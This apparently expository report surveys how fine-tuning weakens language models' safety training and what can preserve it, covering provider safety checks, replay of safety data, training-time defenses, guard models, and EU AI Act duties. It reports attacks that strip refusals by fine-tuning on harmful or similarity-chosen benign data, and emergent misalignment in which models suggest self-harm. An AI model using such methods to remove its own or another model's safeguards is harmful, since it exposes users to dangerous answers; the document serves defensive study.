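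OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, which include illicit advice, propaganda and instructions for self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. The customer learns which categories the model failed, but OpenAI's guide gives neither the test questions nor the thresholds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a training log in which training took 42 minutes and the check took another 13.

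When a customer's model fails, the guide also refers the customer to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, for ideas about additional training data. The Model Spec gives customers part of the objective they lack, but the guide links to the May 2024 version, which is almost a year older than the GPT-4.1 models the guide covers.

These tests fill some of the gap in evaluation, but they measure whether a fine-tuned model is acceptable to the provider, not how much of its safety training it has kept. If the threshold were a 10% failure rate, a model whose failure rate rose from 1% to 9% during fine-tuning would pass. Neither company lists a category for refusing harmless requests. Microsoft's four categories also seem to omit malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, the subjects on which Qi and colleagues found the most damage from fine-tuning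 on harmless data. Screening the training file offers little protection against this damage, because the file contains nothing harmful to detect.

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a dataset that had once passed OpenAI's check now failed with the same seed and settings. The customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analyzing it. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again, and suggested waiting a day or two. Because the test was hidden, the customer couldn't tell whether the test, the training process or chance had changed the result.

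### How much a customer's own measurements vary

OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations. Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, tested how repeatable such measurements are. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on each of two collections of harmless instructions, using five random seeds per combination. Saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data gave 100 checkpoints, and training Llama on its own answers to the same instructions added 50. They measured harmfulness as the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled.

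In the most extreme case, Llama's score after four passes over the Dolly dataset was either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests caused by a choice most users would consider irrelevant. Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same checkpoint repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the choice of each token partly random. The fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average harmfulness in every configuration but had no clear effect on Mistral. More passes over the data either raised the score or left it at the same elevated level.

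A customer who trains once with extra safety examples and once without them therefore can't learn much from a difference of a few points. The study is weaker evidence about forgetting, because it describes both of its models as instruction-tuned but names and links to the pretrained versions, which would have had little safety training to lose.

When Fraser and colleagues trained OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini on the same data, the fine-tuned models were instead safer than the original on average, though scores varied widely between seeds. They suspect that OpenAI added safeguards during or after training, but an outsider can't confirm this. Some of the harmful answers were worse than any they saw from the original, including a threat to kill someone for voting. One training run cost $17.42 on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, so repeating the Alpaca run with five seeds cost about $87.

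During the tests, OpenAI also warned them by email that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign material. The cause was almost certainly ten SORRY-Bench questions about promoting political beliefs, which they then left out. A customer who follows OpenAI's advice to test its own model can thus appear to violate OpenAI's usage policies.

### Training without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards

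Hosted customers can also use prompts to limit the damage. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose "pure tuning, safe testing", which means leaving any safety prompt out of the training file and adding one when the model is deployed. They used the prompt Meta recommended for Llama 2, which instructs the model to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe.

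This goes against the usual advice to keep training and use as similar as possible. The table shows results for models trained on GSM8K. Each cell gives the ASR on 400 direct harmful requests, then the mathematics score, both as percentages. The ASR is the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst of five harm grades.

| Fine-tuning and safety prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
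| Not fine-tuned, no safety prompt | 2.8 / 20.3 | 27.3 / 71.1 |
| Not fine-tuned, safety prompt in use | 0.0 / 6.5 | 0.8 / 69.5 |
| Fine-tuned, no safety prompt | 11.0 / 33.4 | 22.8 / 72.7 |
| Fine-tuned, safety prompt in training and use | 18.1 / 33.5 | 27.0 / 73.1 |
| Fine-tuned, safety prompt in use only | 1.1 / 30.0 | 4.5 / 72.4 |

Fine-tuning didn't make GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe when there was no safety prompt, but it weakened the prompt's effect. With the prompt, the attack success rate was 0.8% before training, but after training with the prompt in every example, the prompt had almost no effect. Leaving it out of the training file preserved most of its effect. This may be because a model trained with the prompt learns to associate it with simply answering the question, although Lyu and colleagues say they don't understand the mechanism well.

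The method is therefore a partial remedy. It preserves the model's response to a safety prompt, but without the prompt, the same Llama still complies with 11.0% of the requests. A customer has to make sure that its users can't remove the prompt.

How much the task score falls depends on the exact wording around each question. Llama lost about three points on mathematics in the table, but it lost 11 when Lyu and colleagues trained it in the Alpaca dataset's format. When they trained it on OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions, adding the prompt afterwards cut the ASR from 36.3% to 2.5% and hardly changed its scores on science questions. The prompt may also make a model too cautious. It lowered the original Llama's mathematics score from 20.3% to 6.5%, and their helpfulness tests contained no harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

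Both models are now obsolete, so a customer would need to check the method on a current one. In a related result, Guo, Ma and colleagues repaired Llama-2 in one prompt format, but the repair carried over poorly to another. This also suggests that fine-tuning changes behavior most in the format it uses.

### Adding safety examples to the file

Lyu and colleagues also added 2,483 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset to Llama's mathematics training data, each pairing a harmful request with a safe answer. Without any safety prompt, the ASR on direct requests fell from 11.0% to 0.3%. But the added requests were similar in style to those in the test. To test unfamiliar requests, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving.

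The original Llama complied with 4 of these requests and the fine-tuned one with 22. Adding the safety examples to the training data reduced this to 14, adding the safety prompt when the model was used reduced it to 5, and doing both reduced it to 4. A customer fine-tuning on the developer's servers can do both, since the methods require only the training file and control of the prompt. The customer would still have to test for over-refusal, which rose sharply when the Queen Mary researchers trained on supplied refusals.

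Microsoft's screening might reject safety examples, because they necessarily contain harmful requests and Microsoft's guide doesn't say that a refusal in the answer makes such an example acceptable. OpenAI's service accepted the ten refusal examples that Zhang, He and colleagues used to repair GPT-4.1.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to make a small number of safety examples more effective. The provider puts a secret prefix of 150 random tokens before each example, and the model learns to associate the prefix with safe behavior. The provider later puts the same prefix before every user's request. The survey presents this as a tool for providers because it requires control over both training and use. A customer that writes the training file and hides its system prompt from users has that control too and could try something similar.

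### What a provider could change in the training run

Providers that host fine-tuning could also protect a model while it trains. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests such defenses against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave broadly. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

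They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to the training data and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The defenses work as follows:

- A KL penalty works as in Learning without Forgetting, on the customer's own data. A similar penalty, LDIFS, applies to internal activations.
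- Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. The direction is the average difference between the model's activations when a prompt tells it to be evil and when a prompt tells it to be helpful. Because the added direction already accounts for the bad behavior, training has less reason to change the weights that way.
- Inoculation prompting does the same with words. Every training example carries the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant", which is absent in use. This is close to a mirror image of pure tuning, safe testing.
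- Interleaving adds harmless questions with helpful answers, equal to 5% of the customer's data.

Kaczér and colleagues also developed a way to select the examples for interleaving. They score each one by

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_aligned is the released model's average loss on the answer, L_misaligned is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained models incoherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

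The table shows Kaczér and colleagues' results as percentages, averaged over the four datasets. The last column shows how often the model gave bad answers in the subject it was trained on. They count a high figure in that column in a defense's favor, because it means the model still learned what was in the file.

| Defense | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Bad answers in the trained subject |
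|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Persona steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving, released model's own answers | 1.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

At most hosted services, only the provider can apply the KL penalty, LDIFS or persona steering, and each has drawbacks as a default. With the KL penalty, the model could not learn algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings. It scored 0% or 1% on the three harder levels, where ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38%. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. With persona steering at the strength used in the table, reinforcement learning on GSM8K lowered a smaller Qwen model's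 score from 66.3% to 38.3%, whereas training without steering raised it to 90.7%.

Interleaving had neither problem, and a customer can do it without the provider's help. Interleaving random examples requires only a public dataset, and using the released model's own answers requires only ordinary access to that model. Selecting examples requires probabilities from both aligned and misaligned models, but a provider could select them once and reuse them for every customer.

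It's doubtful that any of this would preserve refusals. The test questions were ordinary, and the added examples contained no harmful requests. Bach and colleagues' KL penalty, which resembles the one here, barely helped with refusals. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset, although a fall from 18.8% to between 1% and 2% is probably too large to be chance.

Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's guide mentions adding a safety term to the loss or extra examples to the training data. Such measures would fit Fraser and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o-mini became safer, but so would other explanations, such as a filter on the model's answers.

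### Guard models at run time

A customer can also leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and use a guard model, such as WildGuard or Llama Guard, to screen requests, answers or both. This substitutes for retaining the safety training, since it preserves nothing in the model's weights. If the fine-tuned model complies with 20% of harmful requests and the guard catches 90% of those answers, 2% of harmful requests still get a harmful answer, and the rate returns to 20% if the guard is removed.

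Fine-tuning can't damage a separate guard model, and the customer needs nothing from the developer to use one. But a guard enforces its own policy, and WildGuard and Llama Guard differed widely on the same answers in Fang and colleagues' tests. Any harmless answers a guard blocks add to over-refusal, and screening adds computation to each request. A guard that only blocks answers also can't restore a dosage warning that the model has stopped giving.

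Providers also run their own guards. OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide describes classifiers that rate the risk of requests to GPT-5 and later models. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning. If the requests continue, it can end the organization's access, usually after seven days. It can also delay an answer to an individual user until a further check has passed. The models in OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning guide all belong to the older GPT-4.1 family, so these classifiers don't appear to cover them.

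### OpenAI's wind-down and what remains

OpenAI began winding down fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, when it closed the service to new organizations. On July 2, it stopped accepting new jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting new jobs from all organizations on January 6, 2027.

Fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the model they are based on, which will be soon for most customers. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A model trained just before the deadline would last little more than a week, unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases. OpenAI listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. It also scheduled its evaluation tool to close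 on November 30 and recommends that customers move their tests to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI has not given safety as a reason for the shutdown.

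Microsoft is keeping some of the same models open to training for longer. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the company's blog, davevoutila (2026) promised that existing customers could train those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and deploy them until March 31, 2027. The guaranteed training period has now ended, so customers need to check whether training is still available. For the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, the post says training continues until Microsoft retires the underlying model, and deployment continues for a year after that.

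Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and that Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Amazon also provides safety data that customers can mix into their training data when they fine-tune its own Nova models.

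## Developers that supply their safety data: Amazon Nova Forge and OLMo

Amazon is unusual among hosted providers in letting customers train on some of Amazon's own safety data. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched the service, Nova Forge, on December 2, 2025 (*Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). Customers can mix their own data with data Amazon used to train its Nova models, and can start from checkpoints saved at several stages of that training. AWS says in *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* that mixing the data helps preserve general skills and "safety benefits". Info-Tech Research Group puts the entry price at $100,000.

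Ai2 goes further with OLMo by publishing the safety data for anyone to read. Nova Forge and OLMo both supply the missing data, but a user who can read the examples also learns something about the developer's objective.

### Training on data the customer can't see

A Nova Forge customer writes a recipe, a settings file that divides the training mix by percentage between the customer's data and Amazon's. It also divides Amazon's part among categories such as chat, code and translation. One category, "rai" (responsible AI), covers ethics, safety and responsible deployment, and Nova 2.0 adds another for reasoning about such cases. According to AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* guide, Amazon's samples come from the datasets it used to fine-tune Nova, so this is replay with the original data. The customer sets λ by choosing the percentages.

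It is less clear whether customers can read the data. At Amazon's re:Invent conference, a product manager told the audience that "you do get access to" Nova's safety training data, according to an automatic transcript that Kazuya posted as *AWS re:Invent 2025*. But the fine-tuning guide calls the data proprietary, AWS's *Nova Data Mixing* refers to "Nova's internal curated datasets", and in AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge SDK*, users can't change the setting that selects the data catalog. The written documentation describes how to mix the data in but not how to view or download individual examples, so "access" appears to mean use during training.

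Customers therefore can't check whether the examples include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, or remove examples that conflict with their product. A security company that wants its model to analyze malware could lower the share of the whole category, but couldn't remove only the refusals about malware.

### How much safety data the sample recipes contain

Amazon's sample recipes use very little safety data. In the Nova 1.0 text recipe, Amazon's data make up half the mix, and 1% of that half is responsible AI data. Safety data are therefore 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of the mix, or 50 examples in 10,000. The table applies the same calculation to AWS's other examples.

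| Example | Amazon's share of the mix | Safety categories within Amazon's share | Safety share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0, text | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nova 2.0, text | 50% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Nova 1.0, text and images | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Nova 2.0, text and images | 50% | None listed | Unknown |
| Python library example | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The fourth recipe has a general text category that may contain safety data. The last example mixes in only code and mathematics, so a customer who copied it would replay no safety data.

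Published experiments used much more safety data. Alssum and colleagues usually used a buffer 5% the size of the task data, and safety examples made up 10% of Fang and colleagues' training sets. To reach 10% with the Nova 1.0 text recipe, a customer would have to raise the responsible-AI category from 1 to 20 and reduce the other categories to make room.

A small share of safety data may still be enough. The Nova 1.0 text recipe has one safety example for every 100 customer examples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues made Llama-3 safer with random examples from Aegis at the same ratio. Fifty original safety examples also worked well in Alssum and colleagues' experiment, but DER gave them their own term in the loss, whereas Nova's mixing appears to treat a safety example like any other. The Nova recipe's settings are samples, and AWS offers no evidence that they preserve refusals.

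The sample recipes also raise the learning rate gradually over the first 10 or 15 steps, which may help preserve safety training. In tests by Qi, Panda and colleagues, this kind of warm-up protected Llama-2 when it was trained on harmless data.

### Evidence on general knowledge, but not on safety

The best-documented test of Nova's data mixing concerns general knowledge. In the AWS post *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence*, the company's China Applied Science team trained Nova 2 Lite to sort customer comments into 1,420 categories. According to AWS News Feed's summary of the post, training on the customer data alone raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 17 points. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, fell from 0.75 to 0.47. When Nova data made up a quarter of the mix, MMLU accuracy was 0.74 and the F1 gain was 12 points.

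Mixing therefore prevented nearly all the measured loss of general knowledge but lowered the task score by five points. The summary has no figures for refusals or harmful answers, and AWS's launch post has none to support its claim about safety benefits. MMLU scores are a poor substitute for such figures, because a model can lose its refusals while its other scores hardly change, as Mistral did in the Queen Mary experiment.

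### Who tests the result

Customers can measure refusals themselves using AWS's evaluation tools, which include StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. According to AWS's *Evaluating your SageMaker AI-trained model*, this test measures how often the custom model deflects requests relative to the base model, and whether the difference is statistically significant. This is closer to a measure of retention than OpenAI's pass threshold, because it compares the model before and after training. However, AWS withholds the individual answers for this test, so customers can't check why the score changed.

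None of the ready-made tests is designed to measure over-refusal, but a customer can upload XSTest or a similar set. For uploaded tests, AWS does return the model's answers, along with up to 20 alternatives for each token and their log probabilities. These would allow a rough comparison of the two models' output probabilities on safety prompts, though not a full KL divergence.

AWS calls safety a "shared responsibility". It acknowledges that customization can affect safety and fairness. It mentions a "robust adaptation method" that limits the changes, but doesn't explain it. The customer has to test the whole application and decide whether the results are good enough. AWS also moderates the models' answers by default, and under its service terms it may scan deployed Nova Forge models for abuse. These controls can block harmful answers, but they don't show whether the model has kept its safety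 training.

### Starting before safety training

Some customers want less safety training than Nova normally gets. AWS lets approved customers relax its moderation of dangerous activities, sensitive content, fairness and cybersecurity, but keeps controls that protect children and privacy. It recommends that these customers start from a checkpoint with no safety training and adjust the responsible-AI percentage as needed. This makes sense for a company that tests cyberdefenses or moderates abusive posts, since refusals would interfere with its work.

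AWS suggests that ordinary customers who want good general performance as well as good task performance mix Nova data into training from an earlier checkpoint instead of the final one. Nova gets its safety training only in the last stage, so an earlier checkpoint would have to learn to refuse from the mixed-in examples.

The sample percentages look low for that purpose. At 0.5%, a mix of 20,000 examples contains 100 safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues, who also started from pretrained models, needed 500 to 1,000 with a similar amount of ordinary data. Amazon's chat data may also teach some refusals, but a customer who can't read the data can't check.

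AWS now also offers customization of other models, including its own Ergo, but its product page, *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, describes blending in Amazon's data only for Nova.

### What Ai2 publishes with OLMo

OLMo users can download the safety data. OLMo 2's post-training follows Tulu 3, a recipe that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at Ai2 published in 2024 with its datasets, training code and evaluation tools. Its supervised stage uses 939,344 examples, of which about 111,000 (12%) deal with safety: 50,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuard's training data and 10,983 from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline for various reasons. Ai2 also releases the data for the later preference and reinforcement learning stages, as well as intermediate checkpoints. It did the same for Olmo 3 in November 2025.

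An outsider can use these files to run every method that Alssum and colleagues compared, including those that need the original prompts and refusals. Fang and colleagues needed this release for their replay test on OLMo 2, in which the original data worked better than two public datasets.

A medical company that can read the data could find the examples about drugs, see which requests Ai2 trained the model to refuse and which to answer, and change only the examples that conflict with its product. It could also check that the set includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones before replaying it. Lambert and colleagues found that such examples helped prevent over-refusal.

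Publishing safety data could also help with methods that repair weights. Safe LoRA subtracts the pretrained model, and the difference reflects much more than safety training. An OLMo user with enough computing power could repeat the supervised training without the 111,000 safety examples and subtract that model instead, which would isolate the safety training much better. Lambert and colleagues trained a version without safety data for their own tests, and it was less safe, while most of its other skills stayed about the same.

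Even so, the data show what Ai2 decided, but not always why. A user who finds a refusal to a borderline request in the data has to guess whether it follows a deliberate rule or is a mistake by the model that wrote the answer.

### The objective in words

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that explain how their models should behave, but neither document comes with the full training data or the graders that the company uses to score answers in training. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, sets out which instructions take priority and how its models should handle sensitive requests. In the constitution for its Claude models, rewritten in January 2026, Anthropic explains its reasoning at length and relies mostly on the model's judgment, with a short list of absolute prohibitions.

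Such a text can sometimes show what the developer intended when a released model's answer leaves that unclear. If the text permits something that the model refuses, the refusal is probably a mistake. But readers can disagree about how general principles apply to a particular request, and the developer's own graders may resolve those disagreements in ways that an outsider can't see.

Developers have turned written principles into training data. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles, then trained it on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and these comparisons replaced human labels for harmlessness.

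In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI instead put the relevant safety policy in a reasoning model's prompt and collected its reasoning and answers. A judge model that also had the policy selected the best ones. They then trained the model on the selected examples without the policy in the prompt, so that it learned to recall and apply the policy.

An outsider could copy either procedure, but results from a large developer's models may not carry over to small ones. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied Anthropic's method to Llama 3-8B. The model gave fewer harmful answers, but it also became less helpful and showed signs of model collapse, in which a model degrades from training on its own output.

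These experiments train a model to follow a policy, but they don't test whether it then behaves like another developer's released model. A published specification might be more useful for preserving safety training as part of GR-SAP, where WildGuard decided which of the released model's answers to replace. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, a judge that applied the Model Spec would probably be closer to the developer's objective than WildGuard is. Users can't do the same with Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights.

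### Whether publishing safety data helps attackers

Most developers keep their data private. Mistral AI cites protecting its intellectual property and maintaining model quality. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) recommends keeping safety data confidential so that attackers can't choose training data that resemble it. The paper reports that models lose more of their safety behavior when the later training data resemble the safety data.

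The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama-2 models on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request from BeaverTails with Llama-2-7B-Chat's response. For each later task, they built one safety set from the examples most similar to the task, one from the least similar, and one from a random selection. They measured similarity by comparing a model's internal activations at the last token of each example.

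After fine-tuning each model on the task, the researchers measured the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model with 5,000 safety examples. The last column is for models whose later training data also included Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples.

| Later training data | Most similar safety set | Random | Least similar | Random, plus added safety examples |
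|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 45.0 |
| 100 list questions | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 66.0 |
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 23.0 |
| Chat summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 3.3 |

Similarity made a difference of three to five points on the harmless data, and the least similar set did worst on the harmful examples. On a 13-billion-parameter model, the gap reached 10 points for chat summaries but was three or four points for the other three tasks. Some of the 10-point gap may have existed before the later training. Before it, the 13-billion-parameter models trained on similar sets of 5,000 safety examples gave unsafe answers to 16.7% of requests on average, compared with 10.3% for those trained on dissimilar sets.

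The experiment also did not test the attack that worries the researchers, in which someone designs a task to resemble published safety data. The researchers instead chose safety data to resemble a given task. An attacker seems to have little reason to design such a task, since 100 harmful examples produced unsafe answers to about two thirds of requests whichever safety set the model had learned from.

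Even an attacker limited to harmless data can weaken a model's safety training without the developer's safety data. In a preliminary test that used none of Meta's safety data, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* grouped Alpaca's examples by similarity and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 list questions from one group. The share of unsafe answers rose from zero to 56.3%.

The last column of the table is a better guide to what is lost when developers keep their safety data secret. Adding safety examples to the later training data lowered the share of unsafe answers by 18 points for Alpaca and 33 points for chat summaries, far more than choosing a dissimilar safety set did. These examples came from a public collection, so the result shows that good safety examples help, but not that they need to be the developer's own. The OLMo 2 test provides evidence for publishing the developer's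 own examples, though only for one model.

Secrecy also limits who can use the paper's proposed remedy. The researchers suggest that a fine-tuning provider compare a customer's file with the safety data behind several models, then train the model whose safety data are least similar. Customers have to rely on the provider to do this unless the safety data are public, in which case open-weight users could do it themselves.

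A stronger reason for caution is that some safety datasets contain harmful answers, which developers use to show a model what to avoid. Anyone can train a model on those answers, as Alssum and colleagues did with BeaverTails to simulate an attack. A developer could avoid much of this risk by publishing the requests with only the answers it approves. That would be enough for replay, but not for repeating preference training, which also needs the rejected answers.

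## What developers must tell those who modify their models: the EU AI Act

Amazon and Ai2 chose to share their safety data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers that offer models in the European Union to share some information, though this helps an updating party only a little. A developer must describe its model and training data to companies that build on the model, but it doesn't have to hand over safety examples, detailed rules for refusing requests or safety tests. The updating party rarely has duties of its own under this part of the Act, because the European Commission judges the size of a modification mainly by the computing power it takes.

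### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. For a released model, this is normally the developer. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies the model also becomes a provider, so the European Commission gave its interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

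According to the Commission, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Many modifiers won't know the original figure. If they can't estimate it either, a fixed threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose.

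A modifier that crosses the threshold with a model without systemic risk has limited duties. It must document the modification and provide a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, both covering only the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The guidelines don't expressly limit these extra duties to the modification.

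With hosted fine-tuning, the customer may not legally count as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. A provider like OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service never releases the weights, might therefore count as the modifier. The Commission treats a developer's later work on its own model as part of that model's life cycle, so OpenAI's existing duties would presumably cover the fine-tuned version. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the guidelines don't clearly define an AI model, which leaves some cases unclear.

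An updating party can also take on duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, the products built around models. These rules are strictest for high-risk uses such as hiring, and they do not depend on compute. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system if its personnel department uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few job candidates.

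### How far ordinary fine-tuning falls below the threshold

For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the European Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and a user fine-tunes it for three passes on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The user's run processes 3 × 10,000 × 500 = 15 million tokens.

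| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Threshold if the original figure is unknown | About 700 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| The user's fine-tuning run | 15 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The run uses a millionth of the original compute. This share would be the same for a larger model trained on the same amount of text, because the number of parameters cancels out. LoRA would use an even smaller share because it skips most of the gradient calculations for the frozen weights. The user would need about 3.3 billion examples of this length to reach the threshold with three passes.

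The test is about seven times stricter here when the original compute is unknown, but the run is still about 46,000 times too small to count. Fine-tuning on this scale can nevertheless damage safety behavior, as it did in the Queen Mary experiment.

Protecting a model's safety training would add little to the compute counted toward the threshold. Replayed safety examples count as training tokens, but evaluations don't count, so users can test for lost refusals as often as they like without getting closer to the threshold. For models with systemic risk, the compute used to generate private synthetic data also counts, even if the user later discards the data.

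### What a developer must disclose, and to whom

The current law, published on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a developer to keep technical documentation of the model, including its testing process and evaluation results, and to give this to the authorities on request. The main authority is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer must also give companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act.

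Two annexes list the minimum contents of the required documentation. The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers what system builders receive, and Annex XI is a longer list for the authorities. The table compares the two annexes on training compute and on the three things an updating party usually lacks.

| | Authorities, on request | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | How the developer obtained and selected its training data, and their main characteristics | Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated them |
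| Objective | Main design choices, and what the model is designed to optimize for | Intended tasks and the acceptable use policy |
| Safety tests | Testing process and evaluation results | Enough to understand capabilities and limitations |
| Training compute | Yes | Not listed |

Under Article 53, a system builder might learn that the developer used human-written refusals and how it filtered them, but has no right to the examples. The article also protects trade secrets, which would make it hard to demand more. The public gets a summary of the training content, but a summary can't be replayed during later training.

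A company learns from the acceptable use policy which uses the developer forbids. Developers often publish such policies anyway, and the policies leave many borderline requests undecided. Only the authorities receive more useful information about what the developer was optimizing for.

The duty to explain a model's limitations is the best argument for disclosing safety results. A company could reasonably say that it can't understand those limitations without knowing how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests, and how easily fine-tuning changes those rates. But neither Article 53 nor Annex XII mentions refusal rates or requires the developer to share its test questions.

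Companies that modify a model may lack the information they need for the one-third test, which depends on the compute used for the original model. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a law firm's summary, lists that figure among the information for authorities. The formula requires both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, but companies learn the number of parameters and not necessarily the number of tokens.

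The duty to share information also extends only to those who build AI systems. Someone who fine-tunes a model and republishes the weights without building a system may have no right to the information. A company that wants more than the legal minimum can negotiate for it, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines ways to divide responsibility by contract.

### The open-source exemption

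Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documentation unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission excludes licenses that permit only research, or that require a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would endanger public safety.

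The open-source exemption weakens the information duty for the models that outsiders can modify most freely. Its rationale is that publishing the weights and basic information already makes a model transparent, but the missing data and tests matter more for preserving safety training. The Commission acknowledges that an open-source license does not necessarily reveal much about the data used to train or modify a model, which is why these developers must still publish a summary of their training content. To qualify for the exemption, they must also publicly describe the model's capabilities and limitations.

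Most of the small models that researchers use to study fine-tuning fall below the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about a fourteenth of the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A dense model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would reach that threshold at about 111 billion parameters. Its developer would then have to provide the full documentation, no matter how open the license, but that documentation would not include the safety examples.

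### Enforcement as of December 2026

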